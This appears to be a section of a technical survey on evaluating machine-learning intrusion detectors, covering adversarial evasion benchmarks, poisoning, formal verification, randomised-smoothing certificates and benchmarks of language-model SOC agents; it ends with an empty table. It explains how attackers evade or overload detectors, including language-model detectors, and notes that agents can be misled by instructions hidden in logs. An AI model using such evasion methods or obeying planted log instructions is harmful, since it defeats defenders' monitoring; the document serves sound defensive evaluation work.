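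Researchers differ on which features an attacker can change. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* lets the attacker change 42 of 82 features, including packet timing measured over both directions, which Li would not allow. It does not let the attacker change the flags or the initial window size (how much data a computer can receive at first), though Li would. Li also treats the destination port as controllable, but a password-guessing program that switches to another port may find no login service there. A standard would have to publish one list of changeable features for each feature set, with a reason for every entry.

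Li's test changes the directly controllable features and freezes the rest, which makes it too lenient in some ways and too strict in others. Li acknowledges that it permits fractional packet counts and contradictory totals. Rounding the counts to whole numbers on NSL-KDD cut the attack's success by 22% to 26% at the larger budgets. The test also rules out sustained changes in connection rate, which a patient intruder could make. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) prevents fractional and negative counts but does not guarantee that an attacker could produce the resulting flow.

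### What a comparable test must declare

Mukhef (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Network IDS (Structured Data)*, says the field lacks a standardised robustness evaluation with realistic constraints. Two results are comparable only if the testers state the same five things about the attack.

These tests start with an assumption about what the attacker knows. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives the attacker every parameter of the model and calls this deliberately generous, because outsiders can rarely see or query a hospital's internal detector. Li's attacker has public training data and knows the features, but knows nothing about the target model. The attacker therefore trains a substitute model, called a surrogate, on the same kind of data and hopes that whatever fools it will also fool the target.

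Access means what the detector returns to the attacker, which could be a score, only a yes or no, or nothing. The query budget limits how many queries the attacker may make. Li's attacker makes 280 to 560 queries per flow to the surrogate, depending on the data set and the algorithm, and none to the target. Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection*, stopped after 15 rounds, reasoning that more requests to one server would attract the security staff's attention.

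Testers also have to state the permitted changes in network units, such as bytes. In Li's tests, ε = 0.05 is 5% of a feature's range in the training data, or several thousand bytes for a large byte count. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, the same ε corresponds to multiplying a typical feature by about 1.18.

Finally, the success measure can change the result considerably. Li first counts every flow, benign or attack, that the model classifies correctly before the adversary's change and incorrectly after it. For language models on HIKARI-2021, a recording with much encrypted traffic, this gives a success rate of 31%. Counting only attack flows gives 57%. Both figures treat a denial-of-service flow relabelled as a scan as a success, although either label would raise an alert. A defender would want to know the share of attack flows that the model relabels as benign,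 at a fixed false-positive rate, because a detector that flags everything would otherwise score perfectly.

### Two benchmarks, two verdicts on the random forest

Vitorino and colleagues tested four models built from decision trees on CIC-IDS2017, a corrected version of that dataset, and HIKARI. They used 24 features, nearly all about timing. Their attack repeatedly changed each malicious flow, within value ranges learned from the data, until the model classified it as benign or 15 rounds had passed. They then retrained each model with one altered copy of every malicious flow, a defence called adversarial training, and attacked it again. The table gives the recall, in per cent, of two of the models.

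| Data and model | Ordinary training, unmodified attacks | Ordinary training, modified attacks | Adversarial training, unmodified attacks | Adversarial training, modified attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, random forest | 88.59 | 0.01 | 74.30 | 74.12 |
| CIC-IDS2017, LightGBM | 88.09 | 0.05 | 76.01 | 73.05 |
| Corrected version, random forest | 99.92 | 0.01 | 99.20 | 99.08 |
| Corrected version, LightGBM | 99.79 | 0.03 | 99.54 | 86.10 |
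| HIKARI, random forest | 71.84 | 0.01 | 71.59 | 69.46 |
| HIKARI, LightGBM | 72.13 | 0.01 | 72.01 | 15.63 |

Vitorino and colleagues conclude that adversarial training made the models more robust without affecting their performance on regular traffic. But on CIC-IDS2017, the random forest's detection rate for unmodified attacks fell by 14 percentage points, though it also raised fewer false alarms. The same method generated both the altered training copies and the attack, so the results are little evidence of robustness to other attacks. A review by Alatwi and Morisset (2021), *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, describes an experiment in which adversarial training helped against general-purpose attacks but not against one that blended malicious flows with benign ones.

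The benchmark also shows why the choice of success measure matters. On HIKARI, one model with ordinary training had a recall of 14.9% under attack, which is the share of attacks it detected. Its precision stayed at 98.8%, and Vitorino and colleagues took this and similar figures to mean that it still detected more than half of the modified attacks.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* finds nearly the opposite about the random forest. It also uses corrected CIC-IDS2017 data, and it sets the threshold of each of its four models for a 1% false-positive rate. The attacks include FGSM, PGD, a search that repeatedly queries the model's score, and a method designed for decision trees. After every change, the program rounds counts, keeps values within the range of the training data, and puts the minimum, mean and maximum in the right order. With budgets up to 0.2, which let the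 attacker roughly double a typical feature, the four models caught 90.9% to 99.7% of the attacks. The random forest caught 99.3% even when the attacker could change a typical feature fivefold.

On almost the same data, modified attacks reduced one random forest's recall to 0.01% and hardly affected another. The size of the permitted changes and the looser threshold in the second test may each explain part of this difference, but I suspect the features matter more. Vitorino and colleagues gave their model little besides timing features, whereas the other forest had 40 features that the attacker wasn't allowed to change. One of these was the initial window size, which Flood found identifies one denial-of-service tool almost perfectly in CIC-IDS2018. A real attacker can change that value, so a model that relied on it would look robust only because the test didn't allow the change.

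Even a sound robustness score covers only variants of known attacks. When *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* removed a family of attacks from training and tested on it, average recall was 76.2% for the random forest, 40.2% for XGBoost and below 26% for the two neural networks. The project first used altered attacks as a substitute for new ones, but changed course when the real held-out families proved much harder to detect.

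### ETSI's catalogue of techniques

A standard could take its methods from *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024), a technical report from the European standards body ETSI. The report describes methods for testing a single machine-learning component, but it sets no pass marks and does not cover testing the component together with the rest of a system.

The ETSI report's table of adversarial attacks lists 20 techniques, with the knowledge each requires and how each measures the size of a change. Several make sense only for images, such as rotating a picture, and the report doesn't say how to keep altered traffic valid. ETSI defines a perturbation as a "semantically meaningless modification of an input". Anyone can confirm by looking that a picture's meaning is the same, but for a flow record someone has to show that the attack still works.

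This is an example of the oracle problem. An oracle is whatever decides if a test has passed, and for a learned model nobody knows all the right answers in advance. Differential testing works without those answers by giving the same input to a second system and investigating every disagreement. A hospital could run two detectors on a day's traffic and have analysts check only the flows where the detectors differ. ETSI warns that the second system also has errors. Errors that both systems share are worse, because the comparison misses them. In Li's experiments, XGBoost and LightGBM, both built from decision trees, agreed on 98% of CIC-IDS2018 flows, so comparing them would have exposed few faults.

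Coverage measures are meant to show when testing has gone far enough. Neuron coverage is the share of a neural network's units that the test inputs activate. A finer version divides the range of outputs each unit produced in training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. ETSI's formula for neuron coverage counts a unit only if every test input activates it, so adding a test could never raise the score. The measure is useful only if it counts every unit that at least one input activates. These measures don't apply to random forests, which have no neurons. ETSI advises against relying on coverage alone because high coverage doesn't make a network robust.

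### A metamorphic test, worked through

Metamorphic testing avoids the oracle problem by checking a relation between two outputs. In ETSI's example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.3 but does know that it equals the sine of 1.3 + 2π, so a program that returns different values for the two is wrong.

For a detector, one such relation is that a small change in network delay should not make it classify a port scan as benign. Suppose the hospital's sensor sits at its main site and a scan targets a computer there, which answers each probe within a millisecond. A computer at a clinic 20 milliseconds away would answer the same probe after about 41 milliseconds, because the delay applies in both directions. The scan is just as malicious, but each flow lasts about forty times as long, a change far larger than the budgets in the benchmarks above allow.

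To run the test, an engineer takes 1,000 scan flows that the detector flags, from several campaigns, and repeats the scans in a laboratory with the extra delay between the sensor and the target. The sensor builds new flow records from this traffic, so all the features remain consistent. If the detector labels 30 of the new flows benign, it has failed 30 times, and the engineer can count these failures without knowing the correct score for any flow. The engineer then adds the same delay to benign connections and counts new false alerts, because a detector that flags everything would pass the first part of the test.

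Someone who understands networks has to confirm that the relation is valid. It holds for a timing change of 20 milliseconds, but a scan that sends one probe a day is a different detection problem. The method finds only faults that break one of the chosen relations. *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019) reports 19 relations that exposed eight problems in an application that was already in use after the usual training and validation. The relations also detected 29 of the 44 bugs that the researchers planted in a reference version.

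### Corrupted training data

An attacker can also interfere before the detector is trained, as Wenke Lee's team did with fake flows. ETSI says that security testing should extend to training data, but its catalogue contains no technique for this. In a basic test, the tester would train one model on clean data and others on copies with, say, 0.1%, 1% and 5% of the records corrupted, then run them all on the same clean test set. The tester has to state whether the attacker can change labels or only send traffic that the hospital later collects and labels.

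Average accuracy is a weak measure of the damage from poisoning. Alatwi and Morisset describe a poisoning attack that cut the average accuracy of several classifiers to 82.3%, while earlier methods had left it at about 90%. An operator would probably notice such a drop, so a careful attacker would teach the detector to ignore a single attack tool. If that tool accounts for 500 of a million test flows, missing all of them lowers accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. Testers should therefore measure recall for each tool and find out whether the hospital's own data checks would have caught the corrupt records.

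An attacker can poison a model's data using only genuine records. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, study models that classify a flow by consulting a set of labelled examples supplied with it. Their attack only selects which genuine, unmodified flows go into that set, so a check for invalid traffic would not detect it. Language-model agents are also vulnerable to instructions hidden in the logs they read, which requires separate tests.

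### When the search finds nothing

A test with real packets can prove that an evasion exists, but it may find none only because its search was poor. Li attacked the same seven language models on RT-IoT2022 with two algorithms, under the same rules and with almost the same number of queries. One changed the single most effective feature at each step and succeeded in 0.5% of cases on average, so a tester who ran only that one would have reported almost perfect robustness. The other, a version of PGD that adjusts all permitted features together, succeeded in 54%.

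Adding more attacks improves a test, but a stronger attack could always exist, so *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* describes its scores as the worst case over the attacks it ran. For its two tree-based models, it also used an exact search, which solves the evasion problem as a mathematical program, and this confirmed the scores. Such a search can rule out evasion only for the flows it examines and within the stated budget and the 42 features, which excluded changes to the initial window size.

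## Mathematical proof about a detector's behaviour

A guarantee for a whole region of traffic would cover flows that nobody has recorded, which a search over chosen flows does not. Researchers have tried two ways to get such a guarantee. In exact verification, a solver either proves that a model always satisfies a written rule or finds an input that breaks it. In randomised smoothing, the detector classifies many noisy copies of a flow, and a formula uses the vote to calculate how far the flow can be altered without changing the answer.

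### How a solver checks a rule

A neural network consists of units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. Many networks use a type of unit called a ReLU, which passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU is either on or off, and in each state its output follows a straight line. If the solver has determined the state of every unit, the whole network reduces to simple linear arithmetic.

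Take a toy detector with one ReLU and one input *t*, the time since the last connection between the same two computers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It flags a flow if this score is above zero:

score = max(0, 1 − 2*t*) − 0.5

An engineer wants to prove that the detector flags every flow with *t* of at most 0.2. The solver searches for an exception, which would be a flow in that range with a score of zero or less. If the unit is on, the score is 0.5 − 2*t*, which is zero or less only when *t* is at least 0.25. If the unit is off, *t* is at least 0.5. Both cases contradict the limit of 0.2, so the rule holds for all of the infinitely many values of *t* in the region. If the engineer raises the limit to 0.3, *t* = 0.3 is a counterexample, because the unit is on and the score is −0.1.

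A network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, far too many to try. Solvers first calculate the range of values that each unit can receive in the region. If a unit's input is positive throughout the region, the unit is always on, so the solver needs to split the problem only for units that could still be either on or off.

Marabou, a solver of this kind, turns questions about a network into constraint problems and supports designs that include convolutional and graph networks, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applied it to a classifier for a space application and reports that it can return a guarantee, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The result is inconclusive when time runs out or when the network contains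 curved functions that the solver can't resolve completely. On networks with a single layer of ten ReLUs, Marabou always reached a conclusion. One version also writes out a proof when it finds no counterexample, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains, so a customer can check the proof instead of trusting the solver.

Some of what a testing standard would need already exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which the organisers run every tool on the same cloud hardware. All networks use the ONNX file format, and all rules use VNN-LIB. If a detector's maker published its network and rules in these formats, a buyer could repeat the check with a different tool.

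### Writing rules about traffic

Most verification research concerns images and proves local robustness, meaning that no change below a given size alters the answer for one particular image. In *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) instead wrote global rules, each covering every flow that fits a description. They knew of no earlier use of exact verifiers on network intrusion detection. They wrote the rules in Vehicle, a language for stating what a neural network must do. Vehicle then passes the rules to the verifier Marabou.

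Flood and colleagues' detectors read the first few packets of a flow, ten in most of the experiments. For each packet, the detectors receive the size, direction, flags and time since the previous packet. They also use the transport protocol and the time since the last flow between the same two addresses. The researchers avoided averages and totals because these depend on one another, so a rule about them would have to exclude many impossible combinations.

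Their simplest rule is about Nmap, a program that scans networks for open services. Its connections are short, follow one another quickly and begin with packets of predictable size. Written out, the rule is

if *t* ≤ *b*, and *l*ᵢ ≤ *s*ᵢ ≤ *u*ᵢ for packets *i* = 1, 2, 3, then the flow is malicious

where *t* is the time since the last flow, *s*ᵢ is the size of packet *i*, and *b*, *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are limits that the researchers chose. The rule doesn't mention the flags or the gaps between packets, so a proof covers every permitted value of them.

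A normally trained network violated every version of the rule, even after the researchers narrowed the limits. They used PGD, one of the search algorithms from the adversarial tests, to find flows inside the rule's region that the network misclassified, and added them to the training data. Marabou then proved that the network trained this way satisfied the rule. The network also had a perfect F1 score on Nmap traffic, which did not surprise Flood and colleagues because the scans are so alike.

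The first draft of a rule usually fails verification, sometimes because the rule itself is wrong. For instance, a rule for benign traffic might set no lower limit on a flow's duration. Marabou could then return a flow with a negative duration that the network classifies as malicious. No such flow exists, so the researcher adds a condition to exclude it and runs the solver again. Each counterexample takes about 30 seconds to compute, and some rules needed more than 40 rounds.

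This procedure gives a lot of power to whoever judges the counterexamples. If that person wrongly dismisses one as impossible, the revised rule no longer covers a real weakness, and the eventual proof is valid but misleading. Testers should therefore publish each dismissed counterexample with the reason for dismissing it.

Allowing alternatives in a rule can greatly increase the number of checks needed. Flood and colleagues considered a rule that would hold whichever way each of the first ten packets travelled. Each packet is either incoming or outgoing, so the rule would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, separate checks. They kept only four common patterns of direction, which reduced the number of checks to 16 but covered only about 60% of the malicious training flows.

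### The gain on unseen data, and where it came from

Flood and colleagues trained a denial-of-service detector on CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on CIC-IDS2018 and on new attack traffic, which they generated at several connection speeds and with web pages of different sizes. The baseline was the same network without the extra training on rule-breaking flows. They also tested LUCID, a more complex published detector that Marabou can't verify. In a second experiment, they trained on denial-of-service attacks alone and tested on password guessing.

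| Test by Flood and colleagues | Same network, ordinary training | LUCID | Network trained with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, CIC-IDS2018 | 0.558 | 0.542 | 0.911 |
| Denial of service, new traffic | 0.562 | 0.547 | 0.952 |
| SSH password guessing, CIC-IDS2018 | 0.446 | not tested | 0.887 |
| FTP password guessing, new traffic | 0.491 | not tested | 0.894 |

The paper calls these scores F1 in one place and accuracy in another. The baseline is very weak by either measure. The test data are half benign and half malicious, so a coin toss would have an accuracy of 0.5, and a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67. The improvement is still large, and it extends to attacks absent from training, on which most of the detectors in the earlier sections failed.

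This improvement came from the expert knowledge that the rules put into the training data, not from the proof itself. For example, the rules reflect the fact that flooding and password guessing both involve connections in quick succession. Someone could add the same flows to the training data without running a solver. In another experiment, the researchers trained the network to resist small changes around each training flow and verified that it did, but its F1 on the other data set was only 0.579. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* found a gap between robustness and detection of unseen attacks on CIC-IDS2017. The gap also appeared on CIC-IDS2018, where it ranged from 16 to 68 percentage points, depending on the model.

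### A proof covers the written rule

The denial-of-service rules that Flood and colleagues verified cover 83% of the malicious flows in the test data, and those for SSH password guessing cover 57%. The detector may well be right about the remaining flows, but nobody has proved it. Coverage of benign traffic is much lower. The benign rule in the denial-of-service experiment applies to 4,696 of 211,174 test flows, or 2.2%, because it describes only one kind of web traffic. A proof with this coverage would rule out almost none of the hospital's false alarms.

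A solver also doesn't check whether a rule makes sense. The paper's printed rule for Hulk, a flooding tool, ends by requiring the answer "benign". This is presumably a misprint, but a solver would still try to prove it. Another rule, read literally, requires the detector to flag any flow without a regular TCP handshake and web request. That would include every DNS lookup on the hospital's network, though the researchers may have intended the rule only for web traffic. A standard that accepts proofs should therefore require testers to run each rule on recorded benign traffic and report how many flows it would wrongly flag.

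The proof also covers only what happens after data reaches the neural network. The space classifier in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* first processes its data and then applies thresholds and neural networks, but the verification covers only the neural networks. If an intrusion detector's sensor drops packets or splits a connection in two, the proof could still be correct but irrelevant to the actual traffic.

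Solvers can use the same methods to find evasions. Flood and colleagues ran Marabou against a detector of SQL injection, in which an intruder slips commands into a database query. They allowed the hypothetical attacker only to add delays, padding or extra flags to its own packets. Delays were by far the most effective, padding worked only in larger amounts, and flags alone never worked. The search took about 12 hours per flow on a laptop. The researchers consider the resulting flows realisable because of these restrictions, but they don't report a trial with real packets. By the standards of the previous section, the flows still need confirmation.

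The other limit on verification is the size of the network. Verifying one rule about normal web traffic took 41 seconds on a network with 44,000 parameters and five and a half hours on one with 2.8 million, which is 480 times as long for 65 times as many parameters. The language models in Li's experiments are much larger, with eight billion parameters.

Some global properties don't require any knowledge of attacks. Yizheng Chen and colleagues verified such properties in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021). One of them, called small neighbourhood, limits how much a classifier's scores can differ between any two similar inputs. Flood and colleagues object that these properties are unrelated to how attacks work. This also makes them attractive for a standard, because a tester could apply the same property to every product without first describing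 each attack. In *BARS* (2023), Wang, Wang and colleagues object that a global property doesn't show how close a particular flow is to the point where the detector's classification changes, and that operators can't recheck the property as traffic arrives. They prefer randomised smoothing for these reasons.

### A guarantee from noise

Randomised smoothing treats the detector as a black box, so it works on models of any size or design. It makes many copies of a flow's scaled features, *x*, and adds random noise to each copy from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The detector classifies every copy, and the most common answer becomes the answer for *x*. This voting procedure is a new, smoothed classifier. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a hospital that certified it but ran the original detector would have no guarantee.

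Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning answer. Suppose an attacker changes the features by δ, whose length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The cloud of noisy copies moves by the same amount, and some copies may cross into a region where the detector answers differently. The worst arrangement for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the change. A share *p* of the original cloud lies on the near side of this boundary, so the boundary must be a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from *x*. Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. After the attacker's change, the share on the near side is

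Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above one half, and the winning answer keeps its majority, as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

*R* is the certified radius. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved this form of the result in 2019. If *p* is one half or less, the formula gives no positive radius, and the procedure abstains.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the procedure estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. Li uses σ = 0.25, 200 noisy copies and α = 0.001, where α is the accepted chance that the lower limit is too high. If all 200 copies agree, the lower limit is the value of *p* at which 200 agreements in a row would have a probability of exactly 0.001:

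*p* = 0.001^(1/200) ≈ 0.966

Since Φ⁻¹(0.966) is about 1.83, the radius is 0.25 × 1.83, or about 0.46. If only 180 copies agree, the lower limit falls to about 0.82 and the radius to about 0.23. If fewer than 123 agree, the lower limit is below one half and the procedure abstains.

If an attacker can change each of 14 features by up to 0.05, the longest possible change has length √(14 × 0.05²), or about 0.19. This is well within the radius of 0.46 and just within the radius of 0.23.

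No flow can have a radius above 0.46 in this set-up, however stable the detector is, because 200 copies can't support a higher estimate of *p*. With 10,000 unanimous copies the maximum would be about 0.80, which is less than double the radius and takes fifty times the computation. The value of α also matters at network scale, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per flow could produce up to 10,000 radii that are too large each day on a network with 10 million flows a day.

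### Fitting the noise to traffic

Ordinary smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every feature. In network traffic, a change that is trivial for a byte count may be huge for a delay, so one sensitive feature can limit the noise for all of them. BARS, developed by Wang and colleagues, learns a separate noise level for each feature so that the noisy copies of an input fall near the detector's decision boundary. It reports the average radius over all features. Its threat model covers both evasion and false alarms.

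Wang and colleagues tested BARS on three published systems, using 10,000 noisy copies to estimate each *p*. On a recording of the Mirai malware, the average radius for the anomaly detector Kitsune was 0.20 with ordinary smoothing and 0.34 with the simpler version of BARS. Certifying 1,000 samples took about 14 seconds. An exact method, α-CROWN, reached an average radius of 0.30 but took almost four hours, partly because the researchers had to run it with 100 different sizes of change. For CADE, which looks for unfamiliar kinds of traffic, the BARS radii were below 0.02 in three of the four classes.

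The Kitsune figures cover only normal traffic. BARS does not certify samples that Kitsune or CADE classifies as unfamiliar, because Wang and colleagues assume that such samples lie far from the decision boundary. The Kitsune radius therefore guarantees that small variations in normal traffic will not cause a false alarm. It does not guarantee that a modified attack will still be flagged, and an attacker would try to produce samples close to the boundary.

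An average over features can also mislead. A detector might have a high average because it tolerates large changes in twenty features that an attacker can't alter, even if it tolerates almost no change in packet size, which an attacker can alter. BARS shapes its noise according to the detector's behaviour and doesn't consider which features an attacker controls.

A more flexible version of BARS, which also changes the shape of the noise distribution, raised the average radius on the Mirai recording to 0.42, but its guarantee is weaker. The theorem compares the vote on the original flow with a vote on the altered flow under different noise, and that noise depends on the attacker's change. A deployed detector can't draw the matching noise because it has no record of the change. The simpler version uses the same noise for both flows, so its average radius of 0.34 is safer to rely on.

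Wang and colleagues also used the radius to detect attacks. They altered botnet flows until the classifier ACID accepted them as benign, then flagged any flow with an unusually small radius. This caught all the altered flows, with 95% precision. They altered the flows' features, not the packets, so it is unclear how well this method would work on traffic an attacker could send.

BARS failed when Flood and colleagues later tried it on one of their own verified detectors. The learned noise pushed most features below zero, although all features were supposed to lie between 0 and 1. After clipping, the noisy copies produced the same answers as before, and BARS reported radii well above 1, larger than the range of a feature. A tester who saw only the radii would have thought the detector extraordinarily robust. Checking that both the noisy copies and the radii stay within the possible range would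 catch this failure.

Both kinds of smoothing assume that an attacker nudges numbers up or down, but a real attacker can also insert a dummy packet. If a detector reads the first ten packets in order, one insertion shifts every later packet by one place, so a small action causes a large change in the features. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a form of smoothing designed for this problem. In its threat model, an attacker can pad packets, delay them and insert dummies, all in one flow, and the noisy copies include all three kinds of change. The certificate therefore matches the changes that can occur in real traffic more closely than one based on a distance between averages.

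Yan and colleagues tested six traffic classifiers on two data sets, against three published attacks. They report much stronger guarantees than those from ordinary smoothing, BARS or a method for deleted elements, with very little loss of performance on unmodified traffic. They have published the code and data. Reproducing one key result takes about four hours of a person's time and six hours of computing, but the full set of experiments may take several weeks, which a certification scheme would have to allow for.

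### Certificates for language-model detectors

In July 2026, Li applied smoothing to two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, that read a description of a flow and name the type of traffic. The method adds noise only to the features that Li classes as directly controllable by an attacker. The main measure is certified accuracy, the share of test flows for which the answer is correct and the radius is at least a required size. In the table, the required size is the radius that covers a change of 0.05 in every controllable feature, so it is larger for data sets with more of these features.

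| Data and model | Required radius | Certified accuracy | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2018, LLaMA3 | 0.19 | 69% | 8% |
| CIC-IDS2018, Qwen3 | 0.19 | 55% | 14% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 0.25 | 65% | 3% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 0.25 | 100% | 0% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | 0.26 | 3% | 78% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 0.26 | 4% | 60% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3, more noise in training | 0.26 | 66% | 12% |
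| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3, more noise in training | 0.26 | 65% | 3% |

These results depend on training the models with noisy flows. Models trained only on clean data had a certified accuracy of 14% to 57% on the first two data sets, even at a radius of 0.05, and three of the four did no better than chance. Training with the standard two noisy copies of each flow failed on RT-IoT2022, and using four copies fixed this. But four copies also reduced LLaMA3's certified accuracy on CIC-IDS2018 from 76% to 61% at the smaller radius. Developers would have to tune the training method for each network, and a standard would have to prohibit tuning it on the flows used for the certificate.

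Restricting the noise to controllable features makes the certificate easier to interpret, because the guarantee then describes something an attacker can do. However, it doesn't consistently raise certified accuracy. In one comparison, Li took models trained with noise in all features and certified them with noise in a subset. Average certified accuracy was 70% with controllable features and 72% with random subsets of the same size.

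Even so, the guarantee doesn't cover some simple actions. Li counts TCP flags as directly controllable and scales them to 0 or 1. An attacker who sets one extra flag makes a change of length 1, more than twice the largest radius any flow can have at σ = 0.25, so the certificate doesn't cover flag changes at this setting. Li treats the small radius as cautious because an attacker within it can't flip a flag, but real attackers aren't confined to it. At σ = 1, the median radius was 1.83 for Qwen3 on HIKARI-2021, enough to cover a single flag change, but 0.96 for LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS2018, slightly too small to cover one.

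The units are also uncertain. The paper describes scaling a feature by its range in one place and using a standard scaler, which normally divides by the standard deviation, in another. The same radius would allow very different numbers of bytes under the two methods. Certificates should give the radius in bytes, packets and milliseconds, so that a network engineer can judge whether the guarantee would stop an attacker.

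A certificate also doesn't mean that the answer is right. Li took the LLaMA3 model trained on HIKARI-2021 and ran it on CIC-IDS2018, using the three classes that both datasets contain. It was correct on 33.3% of flows, no better than guessing, and it never abstained. Every wrong answer had a positive certified radius. The same happened with the datasets swapped. A hospital that installed such a detector without retraining it could receive a stable wrong answer for two flows out of three.

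Li's test sets are small, with 40 flows for most classes, so the result for each class is uncertain by about 15 percentage points. All classes have equal weight, so certified accuracy doesn't give the false-positive rate that an analyst would need to estimate the daily workload. Each flow also needs 220 runs of the language model, 20 to choose an answer and 200 to estimate *p*, so Li rules out real-time use. At 10 million flows a day, the hospital would need 2.2 billion runs a day.

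### When the detector abstains

A detector that abstains avoids giving an unreliable answer, but somebody still has to decide what happens to the flow. If the hospital lets such flows through, an attacker only has to make the detector abstain. If the hospital blocks them, it also stops unusual but legitimate traffic, and an attacker might be able to cause that. The third option is to send them to an analyst or a second detector.

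Analysts couldn't review all the flows on which the detector abstained. At an abstention rate of 8%, 800,000 of 10 million daily flows would need another decision, about 80 times the number of alerts in the earlier example. Li's rates come from balanced test sets and may not apply to the hospital, but even a rate of 0.1% would double the analysts' work. The rate can also vary between runs with the same settings. For Qwen3 on CIC-IDS2018, it was 14% in one of Li's runs and 23% in another.

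An attacker can deliberately raise the abstention rate, because the certificate guarantees only that the winning answer keeps a true majority within the radius. Near the edge, that majority can be too thin for 200 copies to confirm. If *p* is 0.966 for the earlier flow on which all 200 copies agreed, a change of length 0.19 leaves at least 86% of copies in agreement on average, so the detector still answers. A change of about 0.38 can reduce agreement to around 61%, and the detector would then abstain about half the time, although 0.38 is well inside the certified radius of 0.46.

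An attacker can send flows with little effort, and thousands of borderline ones could fill the fallback's queue while the real attack waits in it or passes through a detector that has started to skip work. If the fallback is an ordinary classifier without a certificate, an attacker can also make the certified detector abstain and then evade the classifier.

Yan and colleagues pair their certified classifiers with an anomaly detector. An attacker has trouble defeating both, because small changes to an attack fall within the certified region and large ones make the traffic look unusual. They report consistently high success against attacks of varying strength, but this result comes from experiments with three attacks and is not a proof about the pair. The anomaly detector also adds false alarms. To test such an arrangement, an evaluator would have to send enough borderline traffic to fill the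 fallback's queue and measure how many real attacks the whole system still catches in time.

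## Tests of language-model agents that investigate and respond

Language-model agents now help investigate the flows that a detector flags or abstains on. An evaluator can't test these agents with a file of labelled flows because most of what they need isn't in the flow record, as in the payroll example. The evaluator has to provide logs for the agents to search.

The evaluator also has to examine how the agent reached its verdict. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same agent may run different searches each time it investigates the same alert. Its verdict can also be correct without enough evidence to support it. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web server log that shows a request to print the password file, followed by a status code for success. A model that reports a theft may be correct, but the log shows only that the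 request arrived and the server answered. To establish a theft, the model would also need a system record of the command running and network traffic containing the file's contents.

In their benchmark, models receive 216 bundles of such records and must say how far each attack had progressed, with a reference for every step of the reasoning. The best of eight models chose the right stage in 44% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing among the four equally common answers. The best F1 for reasoning was 55%, and the models with the most accurate answers often did not have the highest reasoning scores.

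### From exam questions to investigations

*CyberSOCEval* (2025) is a multiple-choice exam that tests language models for work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that handles an organisation's alerts. Half of the exam asks about reports from a sandbox, an isolated computer that runs suspicious programs and records their behaviour. A language model wrote the questions and answer options for this half. The other half asks about published reports on attackers. The exam uses two scores, which *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) explains. Exact match gives credit only for choosing all the correct options and no others. The Jaccard score is the number of correct options chosen, divided by the number of options that are chosen, correct or both. If A and C are correct and a model picks A, B and C, it scores 0 on exact match and 2/3 on Jaccard.

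*OrgForge-IT* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for detecting malicious insiders, objects that such questions don't require a model to find evidence in raw logs. SentinelOne, a security vendor, adds in *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* that the exam doesn't test whether a model can handle several alerts at once or decide when to escalate.

For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) carried out eight multi-stage attacks on a fictional company's Microsoft cloud account and collected 57 tables of logs. They drew a graph linking each alert to the users, addresses and files it mentions. A language model wrote each question from two alerts in the graph, giving the first as a starting point and asking for something linked to the second. The agent being tested must find the answer by querying the log database. The test has 589 questions, and a correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer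 that contains the last intermediate finding earns 0.4, the finding before that adds 0.4², or 0.16, and so on, so partial credit never exceeds 2/3 of a point.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average in the paper, 0.606. Because this average includes partial credit, it isn't the proportion of questions the model answered correctly. Microsoft (2025) reported in October that the best result from combining several prompting techniques was 56.3%. Both figures come from 2025 models and are weak evidence of how present models perform.

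Newer models do very well on a similar task. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents on Boss of the SOC, a public competition from the software company Splunk, with 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. Agents could search the competition's logs and look up addresses and files in outside services. A correct answer earned the official points minus a penalty for any hints. The researchers also ran the models without tools to find out how much they could answer from memory or by guessing. The table gives the July 2026 scores as percentages of the total points.

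| Model | No tools, question only | No tools, earlier answers supplied | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
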